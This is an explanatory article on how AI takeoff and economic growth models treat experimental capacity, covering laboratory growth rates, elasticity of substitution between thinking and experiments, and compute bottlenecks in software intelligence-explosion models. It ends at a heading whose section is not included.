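# Assumptions about experimental capacity growth in AI takeoff models

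## What experimental capacity is and why takeoff models need a growth rate for it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming research and the economy. Economists and AI forecasters build models of this period to estimate how fast it could go. Most of them start from the supply of thinking: how many AI systems can run, how capable they are and how quickly they improve. Research in chemistry, biology, materials science and engineering also takes physical work, and so it depends on experimental capacity. This is the amount of physical experimental work that existing laboratories, instruments, test facilities and pilot plants can do in a year. (A pilot plant is a small factory in which engineers try out a production process before they build it at full size.)

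If AI makes ideas and analysis abundant while experimental capacity grows slowly, laboratories could limit the speed of a takeoff in these fields. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who study automated industry at the research group Forethought, remark that some technologies may not accelerate until the physical infrastructure for experiments expands. Anyone who models a takeoff therefore makes an assumption about how fast laboratories can multiply, even if they leave laboratories out of the model.

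### Where thinking stops and experiments begin

Some research needs no laboratory. In mathematics, a computer can both produce a candidate proof and check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after posing about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) contrasts this episode with the experimental sciences. The paper describes an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty. The program's managers choose six to synthesize, but only two fit the instrument schedule. With a hundred times as much AI, the same program would start from a million compositions and still measure only two, though probably better ones.

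Scientists already report something like this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed scientists about their use of AI and found that bottlenecks were moving toward physical experimentation and validation. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of the 637 respondents, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. They also relied on respondents' impressions and did not count untested hypotheses.

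Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how gains in research output differ between fields, both with current AI and in a future where AI does every non-physical step of research. In computational fields, the estimated gain is about twofold with current AI and up to sixteenfold in the more extreme scenario, while laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry, as Daniel Walker reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's economists present these figures as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

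### What makes up experimental capacity

To do an experiment, a laboratory needs a building with suitable power, ventilation and safety equipment. It also needs instruments, technicians or robots to handle the samples, and consumables such as reagents and cell cultures. A new industrial process may need a pilot plant as well. A shortage of any one of these can leave the rest idle. DeBardeleben points out that a specimen may need preparation, and a facility may need a safety review, before an instrument can run.

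Experimental capacity is the number of facilities multiplied by the number of experiments each one runs in a year. A hundred laboratories that each run a thousand experiments a year have a capacity of 100,000 experiments a year. The growth rate of capacity is approximately the sum of the growth rates of the two factors, so if the number of laboratories grows by 10 percent a year and the experiments per laboratory by 5 percent, capacity grows by about 15 percent.

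Managers can increase the number of experiments per facility faster than they can build new facilities, but many of these gains come only once. Running a laboratory all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 gives about four times the instrument time, and then there are no more hours to add. Scheduling also cannot remove the time that cell lines take to grow or reactions take to finish. For much of science, "the lab sets the pace", in the words of Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. Doubling the number of laboratories can double the number of experiments run in parallel, but it does not shorten these delays, and a drug trial that depends on the result of an earlier trial still has to wait for it.

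How much scientists learn from each experiment is a separate quantity, and AI can raise it without adding laboratories. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI research agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. Five drugs are too few to measure an effect, but the case illustrates how better choices can get more out of the same kind of bench work. Institutions could also ration access by the expected value of each experiment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI agents and institutions negotiate for scarce physical resources on this basis.

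MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely heavily on gains of this kind. They acknowledge that research needs physical capital "like lab equipment and pilot plants", and that when this capital is limited, each addition of AI thinking helps less. But they expect scientists with abundant AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing the most useful experiments, to reuse old data, and to replace some experiments with simulations. How much these methods can achieve probably varies a lot by field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes each biomedical test as "slow, costly, and partially informative", so even a well-chosen test leaves some doubt. A simulation is also only as reliable as the measurements scientists have used to check it.

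### Growth rates, doubling times and explosive growth

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of *g* per year doubles in 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Continuous growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. The difference is small at low rates and large at high ones. For example, a continuous rate of 70 percent doubles a quantity in a year, while adding 70 percent once at the end of the year multiplies it by only 1.7.

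| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after 18 months | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | about 23 years | 1.05 times | 1.35 times |
| 35% a year | about 2 years | 1.7 times | 33 times |
| 70% a year | about 1 year | 2.9 times | about 1,100 times |

The world economy has grown at about 3 percent a year since 1900, the slowest rate in the table. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, considered whether AI could raise that rate to 30 percent, so that the economy would double every two or three years. Explosive growth usually means world output growing at about that rate or faster, which no one has ever observed. In the full report, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

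The table includes 18 months because some forecasters expect a takeoff to be that short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In that time, laboratories that grow at 3 percent a year expand by about 5 percent, and even laboratories that double every year do not quite triple.

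Other researchers measure takeoff by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Laboratories have much more time to grow under this definition, because a slow takeoff includes years of rapid but not yet extreme growth. By contrast, an AI could surpass every human scientist at reasoning while the world's laboratories have barely grown. Two forecasters can therefore both predict a "takeoff" but expect very different amounts of laboratory construction.

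### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Whether slow laboratory growth holds back discovery depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

Suppose a bakery develops new breads with one recipe writer and one test oven. If every recipe needs a test bake and nothing can replace it, the elasticity is zero, and hiring nine more writers won't speed up development because their recipes will have to wait for the oven. If the writers can work out on paper how nearly any loaf will turn out, the elasticity is high, and the bakery can expand its range with hardly any test baking.

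Research probably lies somewhere between these cases, where the exact elasticity matters a great deal. Suppose that writing and baking start out equally important. At an elasticity of one, a hundred times as many writers would produce ten times as many new breads, and adding more writers would always increase output. At an elasticity of one half, even an unlimited number of writers could only double the bakery's output. Near that ceiling, new breads can increase only as fast as ovens do. Similarly, if the elasticity between thinking and experiments is below one and AI makes thinking abundant, the growth rate of discovery ends up close to the growth rate of experimental capacity. This is the main reason a takeoff model needs a number for that growth rate.

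Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) caution in *Science at the Frontier* that gains in some research tasks may do little for progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. They calculate that if laboratories and physical labour do not grow at all, AI would have to supply about 3.7 times as much extra thinking as before to make technological progress ten times faster. They raise this figure to ten to be conservative, and still judge a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not. But their calculation uses an elasticity of exactly one, at which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. At a lower elasticity, the speed-up might stay below tenfold however much thinking AI supplied. Their other arguments do not depend on this choice. For instance, they note that overall progress is an average across fields,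 so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if particle physics did not advance at all.

### Three ways to treat laboratories in a model

Takeoff models differ in what they imply about experimental capacity, and they fall into three groups.

Some takeoff models leave out experimental capacity or hold it fixed. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* includes computing power, AI capability and safety knowledge, but not laboratories. This is a reasonable simplification for research on AI itself, where most experiments run on computers, but it leaves open how fast chemistry or medicine would move. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI that speeds up AI research, has a similar gap, since it leaves separate research sectors for software, hardware and data to future work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation includes physical inputs but keeps them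 constant.

**Capacity that grows with general output.** In the growth models that Davidson reviewed for Open Philanthropy, people invest part of the economy's output in capital, such as equipment and factories, which produces more output. This feedback loop normally weakens because each new machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the loop can become strong enough for explosive growth. Laboratories are part of capital, so they grow at the same rate as the rest if their share of it stays constant. They would double in about 23 years in an economy that grows at 3 percent a year, and in about two years at 35 percent.

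In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more of themselves, so physical production accelerates. Robots that can build factories could presumably build laboratories too, which would expand experimental capacity, but this is an inference because the estimates here are for industry as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that automated industry could double in about a year. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and finally industry builds things with atomic precision.

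Three quantities largely determine which treatment is most accurate. One is buildout time, the time from the decision to build a facility until it does useful work. If buildout takes three years, no laboratory ordered at the start of an 18-month takeoff will open before the takeoff ends. A model with fixed capacity would then be nearly right for that period, apart from laboratories already under construction and existing buildings that can be converted.

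Robot cost determines how fast automated industry can pay for its own expansion. If a robot earns back its price in a year, after running costs, and its owner reinvests all the earnings, the stock of robots can more than double annually. With a payback time of five years, the stock can grow by only about 20 percent a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

The share of investment that goes to laboratories matters just as much. An economy could double every year and gain no experimental capacity if investors put the new capital into chips, power plants and more robots. If they instead raised the laboratories' share from 1 percent to 4 percent, spending on new laboratories would quadruple even without economic growth. But investors could repeat such an increase only a few times before running out of other investment to divert.

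## How growth equations turn laboratories into discoveries

The idea production function mostly determines whether laboratories can limit growth in a takeoff model. This equation relates research inputs, such as scientists and equipment, to technological progress. Economists write it in three main ways, and the choice matters most when AI multiplies research labour while laboratories stay the same.

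### Models with researchers only

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained growth as the result of deliberate research by firms that seek profits. His idea production function has two inputs:

new designs per year = δ × H × A

In the equation dA/dt = δHA, H is the human capital in research, roughly the number of researchers weighted by their skill. A is the stock of existing designs, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A shows that technology grows at the rate δ × H, so a hundred times as many researchers would make it grow a hundred times as fast. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990) point out in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* that physical capital has no value in research under this equation. In this model, AI could therefore speed up drug discovery a hundredfold without any additional laboratory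 equipment.

In 1995 Charles Jones, another growth economist, proposed a more general version:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents equal one. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth criticises models of this kind for relying on a knife-edge condition. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth is steady only when φ equals exactly one, and any small difference eventually sends growth towards infinity or zero.

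The evidence favours a value of φ below one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use λ = 1 and φ = −2, based on later work by the same group. At these values, a one-time hundredfold increase in researchers raises the growth rate of ideas a hundredfold at first, but the effect fades as the easier discoveries run out. In the long run, the growth rate of ideas is λ/(1 − φ) times that of research labour, or one third of it at these values. If AI research labour doubled every year, the stock of ideas would eventually grow by about 26 percent a year.

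These models also allow a feedback loop. Open Philanthropy's report describes how, until about 1880, better technology raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can spend the extra output on more AI systems. If researchers are the only research input in a model, laboratory constraints cannot slow this loop.

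Some economists still leave laboratories out of their models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) divides research tasks between AI and human researchers, and its research equation has no separate term for equipment. This is a sensible simplification for studying whether AI leads firms towards more radical or more incremental inventions, but the model can't show whether a shortage of laboratories would hold those firms back.

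### The lab-equipment specification

Rivera-Batiz and Romer compare Romer's equation with one in which research uses the same inputs as manufacturing, in the same proportions. These inputs are skilled labour, unskilled labour and capital goods, such as personal computers and oscilloscopes. Economists call this the lab-equipment specification. Since research and manufacturing follow the same recipe, the equation simplifies to:

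new designs per year = B × the output that the economy gives up for research

B is the number of designs researchers get from each unit of output. As long as research keeps the same share of output, laboratories grow as fast as the economy.

Suppose AI multiplies labour a hundredfold throughout the economy, and labour accounts for 70 percent of costs. Before anyone builds more capital, output and research both rise about 25-fold (100 to the power 0.7). Companies then invest part of the additional output in machines, buildings and laboratories, which raises output again. Scarce equipment reduces the initial gain from a hundredfold to 25-fold, but it never limits how far output can eventually rise, because the equation has an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and capital.

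The lab-equipment specification also assumes that resources can move into research immediately and at no extra cost. Giving up one unit of manufactured goods always yields B designs, however large or sudden the shift. But a car factory's presses can't grow cell cultures, and a new laboratory takes time to build. A model of this type can therefore project faster growth in experimental capacity than builders could achieve.

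In another respect, the equation may be too pessimistic. Under it, existing knowledge does not make researchers more productive, so AI could not speed up research by studying old designs and data. Rivera-Batiz and Romer chose both equations partly because they are easy to solve, and write that neither fully describes research.

### Laboratories and researchers as separate inputs

Laboratories can become a lasting bottleneck only if a model counts them separately from researchers and limits how well one can replace the other. The usual way to do this is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

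F = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × R^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

F is the combined research input that produces ideas. K is research capital, such as laboratories and instruments, and R is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight w is capital's share of research costs at the starting point. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which stays the same however many researchers there are for each laboratory.

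Let K and R both start at one, so that F is also one. Now let AI increase R without limit. If σ is below one, then r is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The term for labour therefore vanishes, and the equation becomes:

F = (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)) × K

The expression in front of K is the ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited thinking can multiply the research input from existing laboratories. For the bakery with one test oven, where w and σ are both one half, the ceiling is two. Once research is close to the ceiling, F can grow only as fast as K.

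The table shows the research input for a capital weight of 0.3, as a multiple of its starting value.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 15 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 14 | 53 | 123 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | 630 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the elasticity makes little difference to research input, so we can infer very little about the ceiling from the early gains from AI. With 10,000 times the labour, research input is about a hundred times larger at an elasticity of one than at 0.6.

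Long before the ceiling is reached, adding laboratories raises the research input more than adding the same percentage of labour. At the starting point, 10 percent more labour raises the research input by about 7 percent, and 10 percent more laboratories raise it by about 3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a hundred times the labour, the same increases raise it by about 2 percent for labour and 7 percent for laboratories.

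The ceiling also depends on the capital weight. At an elasticity of 0.7, it is about 5 in a field where equipment accounts for half of the costs and about 215 where equipment accounts for a tenth. A single ceiling for all of science would hide large differences between fields such as particle physics and software engineering.

AI can also raise the ceiling by making each laboratory more productive. If AI chooses experiments so well that scientists learn twice as much from each one, the effect is the same as doubling K, and a ceiling of 17 becomes 34. But this is again a one-time gain unless the experiments keep getting better. If F replaces research labour in Jones's equation, and λ = 1 and φ = −2, then in the long run ideas grow a third as fast as effective laboratory capacity.

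### Estimates from US research spending

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) fitted a CES function to US data for 1968–2019 in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper. They measured research output by the number of new patent applications, and research labour by hours worked in scientific and technical occupations. To measure research capital, they added up past investment in research and development (R&D) and wrote off 15 percent of the stock each year, because equipment wears out and becomes obsolete.

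The elasticity estimate comes from fitting two equations together, the CES function and an equation relating spending on each input to its quantity. When two inputs are poor substitutes, the scarcer one takes a growing share of spending, so changes in these shares are evidence about the elasticity.

The elasticity is hard to estimate because researchers and equipment also become more productive over time, at rates nobody observes directly. A low elasticity combined with one history of productivity can fit the data about as well as a higher elasticity combined with another. Growiec and colleagues therefore tried several assumptions about productivity. In the two versions that fitted best, researchers became about 1.1 percent more productive each year, while the productivity of research capital moved in a long wave. The elasticity was 0.793 in one version and 0.760 in the other. In both, they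 could reject an elasticity of one, the value in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation. Their other assumptions gave elasticities between 0.74 and 2.5 but fitted the data less well.

The estimates stayed below one when Growiec, McAdam and Mućk measured research output differently. They obtained 0.6 to 0.8 using the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain, and 0.5 to 0.8 using highly cited patents. An earlier version of their paper, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, also varied the measures of labour and capital and found elasticities from 0.64 to 0.84.

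The ceiling is extremely sensitive to differences within this range. The version with an elasticity of 0.793 and an assumed capital weight of one third implies a ceiling of about 67. The version with an elasticity of 0.760 and an estimated weight of 0.42 implies a ceiling of about 16. Even if the weight of 0.42 is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the elasticity allows a ceiling anywhere from about 5 to more than 600. The estimates are therefore much better evidence that a ceiling exists than they are for any particular height.

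Research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and research labour by 2.1 percent over 1968–2014, according to the earlier version of Growiec and colleagues' paper. The 2023 version gives the same averages for 1968–2019. At 3.4 percent, research capital doubles in about 20 years. But after adjusting both inputs for productivity, Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital grew more slowly than labour and held research back. In their view, the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce, but the ideas themselves have not become harder to find.

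That conclusion depends on using patents as the measure of ideas. When they use total factor productivity instead, they find that researchers became about 2.5 percent less productive each year, which agrees with Bloom and colleagues. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that US firms obtain more patents per unit of R&D input than they used to, but that firm growth has declined after accounting for patents. This supports the more optimistic view of patenting, but the paper combines research inputs, so it does not show how well researchers can replace laboratories. Economists have made separate estimates for AI research, where much of the equipment is computing power.

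### Why research capital is a poor count of laboratories

Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as physical equipment, from computing facilities to the Large Hadron Collider. But their data come from R&D investment in the US national accounts, which treat research spending, including salaries and materials, as investment in knowledge. When a software company hires twenty engineers to do research, measured research capital rises even if nobody builds a laboratory. The accounts record purchases of laboratory buildings and instruments separately, under structures and equipment.

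The series is therefore closer to a stock of past research effort than to a count of laboratory equipment. An elasticity based on it partly measures how well today's researchers can replace the work of earlier researchers, so the true elasticity between thinking and experiments could be higher or lower. Similarly, the 3.4 percent growth rate does not measure how fast laboratories have multiplied. The measure of research labour is also rough, since it includes dentists, pharmacists and chiropractors.

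The series is still useful as a record of how much society has invested in research. Since the early 1980s, R&D assets have made up about 8 percent of US capital other than housing. This stable share fits the lab-equipment specification, in which research keeps pace with the economy. The stock has also grown faster in the past, averaging 6 to 7 percent a year over a longer period that includes the Second World War, when defence research caused public R&D capital to jump. The slow growth of recent decades is therefore not a natural limit, although even at the longer-period average the stock takes 10 to 12 years to double.

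### Slowly improving tasks

Jones and Tonetti study bottlenecks across the whole economy. They divide all work into tasks that either people or machines can do, and they assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Tasks that improve slowly are "weak links" that limit total output. For example, designing a house in a second does not help much if the electrician still needs a week to wire it.

The elasticity is based on studies of how capital and labour replace each other across the economy, many of which find values near one half. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have grown as computers became cheaper.

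To show how strong weak links can be, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by this factor:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The same formula gives the ceiling for research, where 1 − s is the share of costs that thinking cannot replace. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent. If cognitive work is a third of the economy and AI became infinitely productive at all of it, output would rise by 50 percent. At an elasticity of 0.75, output would instead more than triple.

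Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades with a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of the economy's tasks that machines had taken over in the past. By this estimate, people did about two thirds of tasks in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks also grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

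When the simulation continues these trends, growth accelerates very slowly. Output per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. If AI also makes research permanently 25 percent more productive, the gain by 2040 is 22 percent. In one scenario, machines eventually do every task and growth becomes explosive, but for the first 75 years growth follows almost the same path as in a scenario where people keep some tasks forever.

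A simplified calculation explains the delay. Suppose income X starts at one and grows at the rate g × X^(Φ − 1), where Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years. In the model, Φ is 1.4 and growth starts at 1.4 percent a year, so this takes 178 years. Jones and Tonetti call their results very preliminary and expect the numbers to change, particularly because they depend on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation.

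The simulation gives only indirect evidence about laboratories. It uses a lab-equipment specification, so research spending is a constant share of output and laboratories grow with the economy. The tasks that improve slowly are those that people still do, such as caring for a patient with dementia. Experiments would also be weak links as long as they need human technicians. If robots did the same work, it would count as a task that improves quickly.

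Much therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In the historical estimates, the share of tasks that people do shrinks by a little under 2 percent a year, halving in about 40 years. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast this work with a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, in which growth can accelerate towards infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Anyone who expects AI and robots to take over most of the remaining work within a few years would reject Jones and Tonetti's timetable, even if they accept an elasticity of one half.

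### Whether past estimates apply to AI researchers

Historical changes in research inputs are tiny compared with those in a takeoff. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research labour almost tripled over half a century and research capital grew more than fivefold, so capital per researcher only about doubled. A takeoff could multiply research labour hundreds of times while laboratories barely grow. No one has observed research under such conditions, and using a CES function means assuming that the elasticity would stay the same.

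The estimates also describe human researchers, who have limited time to read, calculate and plan. If AI systems could use old data and simulations in place of as many experiments as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the elasticity would be higher than in the past. Jones and Tonetti's model supports part of this argument. In the model, when firms can change which tasks they automate, capital and labour replace each other more easily than the elasticity between tasks would suggest.

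However, the elasticity could also fall as thinking becomes more abundant. Once AI systems have learned nearly all they can from existing data, further analysis adds little until new measurements arrive. Laboratories also need time to reorganise their work around AI, and an 18-month takeoff would give them much less time than the decades that the historical estimates cover. Those estimates are a reasonable starting point, but they could be wrong in either direction.

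Modellers must also decide whether to count AI as labour or capital. Growiec and colleagues speculate that AI algorithms may be the most promising kind of research capital. In their results, the productivity of research capital fell until the early 1980s, rose sharply as universities and laboratories adopted computers, and levelled off around the 2008 financial crisis. AI could cause another such rise by helping scientists get more from their instruments, which would lift the ceiling. But a model that simply adds AI systems to the stock of research capital, K, would remove the ceiling, because K would then grow as fast as AI does. In such a model, a thousand more copies of a program could substitute for a thousand more microscopes.

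## Takeoff models that count only computing power as experimental capacity

Most of the detailed takeoff models cover research on AI itself, where an experiment is usually a computer run. For example, a developer might test a new training method by training a small AI model with it and measuring the result. This research depends on computing power as chemistry depends on laboratories and instruments, so the takeoff models treat computing power as experimental capacity. They rarely include laboratories for biology, chemistry or materials. They differ in whether the supply of chips can grow and in how much a shortage of chips slows research.

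### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with an 80 percent range from under one year to more than twelve. The report predates the AI systems that now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so its forecasts are mainly of historical interest. Its assumptions about research equipment are still worth examining because they are more explicit than those of most later models.

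Davidson's model measures AI progress by "effective compute", which is the quality of the software multiplied by chip performance per dollar and by the money spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that automating all tasks would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent of them. At each step, the simulation calculates which tasks AI can do. The additional AI labour then expands the economy and improves software and chips, and these improvements let AI do more tasks in the next step.

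*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a summary of the mathematics, lists three CES functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research. In the first two, a fixed fraction of tasks needs machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can take these tasks over, so output would be limited even with an unlimited number of AI systems. In the software research function, computing power for experiments replaces the equipment.

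Davidson set a much higher ceiling for progress in chip research than for world output. If AI automated all cognitive work and nobody added equipment, he guessed that world output would rise about sixfold, while chip research would progress about 100 times faster. He called this a "wild guess". He based the difference on a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest human minds run on computers at a hundred times human speed. He thought these minds could speed up research a lot but could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much with today's technology.

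Davidson used −0.5 for the CES exponent *r* (his ρ) for goods and services, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. By the ceiling formula, a sixfold ceiling then implies an equipment weight of about 0.4. A hundredfold ceiling in chip research would imply an elasticity of about 0.83 with the same equipment weight, or about 0.79 with a weight of 0.3. These elasticities follow from Davidson's guesses, so they are not separate evidence, but they are close to the 0.76 and 0.79 that Growiec and colleagues estimated from US research spending. If chip research had the same elasticity and equipment weight as the rest of the economy, its ceiling would fall from 100 to six.

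The thought experiment is more convincing for some kinds of research than for others. Billions of fast minds could compare chip designs in simulations, but they would still have to wait for a factory to make prototypes. In drug research, they would have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Davidson gave the hundredfold figure for chip research only.

The equipment for chip research also grows in this model, and its growth rate is the closest Davidson comes to an explicit assumption about laboratories. Labour and capital in chip research grow by about 4 percent a year until investors recognise AI's economic potential, and by about 17 percent a year afterwards. Davidson based the higher rate on a rough reading of how fast research had grown in the chip industry and in other fields, including US defence and space research after the Second World War. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff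 lasts about five years, during which the equipment would grow about 2.3-fold, or somewhat more because growth in the wider economy also speeds up investment.

Davidson therefore expected research equipment to take about four years to double, even in an industry with sudden and very large demand. He thought spending could plausibly jump faster at first, but was unsure whether the industry could use that much money productively.

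The model has no corresponding growth rate for the rest of science, because Davidson did not model how AI would automate research outside software and chips. General productivity improves at a rate he set in advance. A faster takeoff in this model brings more AI labour and output, but not earlier discoveries in medicine or materials science.

### Models with a fixed amount of computing power

Many recent models study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving its own software, with little or no new hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

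In these models, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But improvements become harder to find. Modellers compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above one, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the returns stayed at these levels and no other bottlenecks emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

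A shortage of experiments could be a bottleneck in AI takeoff, and some models leave it out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for an intelligence explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

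An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations when the inputs are based on recent AI progress. But the model uses chips only to run AI researchers and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion. Including this constraint could only lower the 49 percent, though it is unclear by how much.

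*Pseudocode for the model* describes a more detailed takeoff simulation, with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments that each have their own times for design, programming, running and analysis. The simulation can therefore separate the work that faster thinking can shorten from the time a computer needs to run the experiment. All the experiments in the pool are software projects, though a similar model of chemistry could include reaction times and the queue for each instrument.

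*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out another simplification in the model, which ignores the possibility that more computing power would allow new kinds of experiments. In laboratory science, for example, a more powerful microscope can show structures that no number of weaker microscopes could reveal. For such discoveries, the number of instruments is a poor measure of experimental capacity.

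### Two opposite estimates for AI research

Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop a software explosion depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, an explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

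The estimate of the elasticity uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in this period. The elasticity is above one if a firm responds to a 10 percent change in this relative price by changing its ratio of computing power to staff by more than 10 percent, and below one if it changes the ratio by less.

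Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on what they counted as the research input. When they counted units of computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs close in size to a firm's largest training run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

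Suppose a developer buys ten times as much computing power for research, but its largest AI model also takes ten times as much to train. In a takeoff model that counts only computing power, experimental capacity has grown tenfold, even though the developer can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

The data are too weak to show which measure is better. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. However, if computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed dramatically.

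A year later, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but researchers do not know whether experiments need to scale this way. Developers can already predict some results from very small runs, though other small runs may show little about what works at a much larger scale.

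Laboratory science has a similar problem of scale. A chemist may be able to test a reaction in a few drops of liquid, and automation can multiply such tests at a modest cost. An engineer testing the same reaction at the scale of a large reactor may have to build a pilot plant. If a model counted each test as one experiment, it could show rapid growth in experimental capacity while the supply of pilot plants stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu's elasticities don't apply to either case, since they come entirely from AI developers.

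### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection

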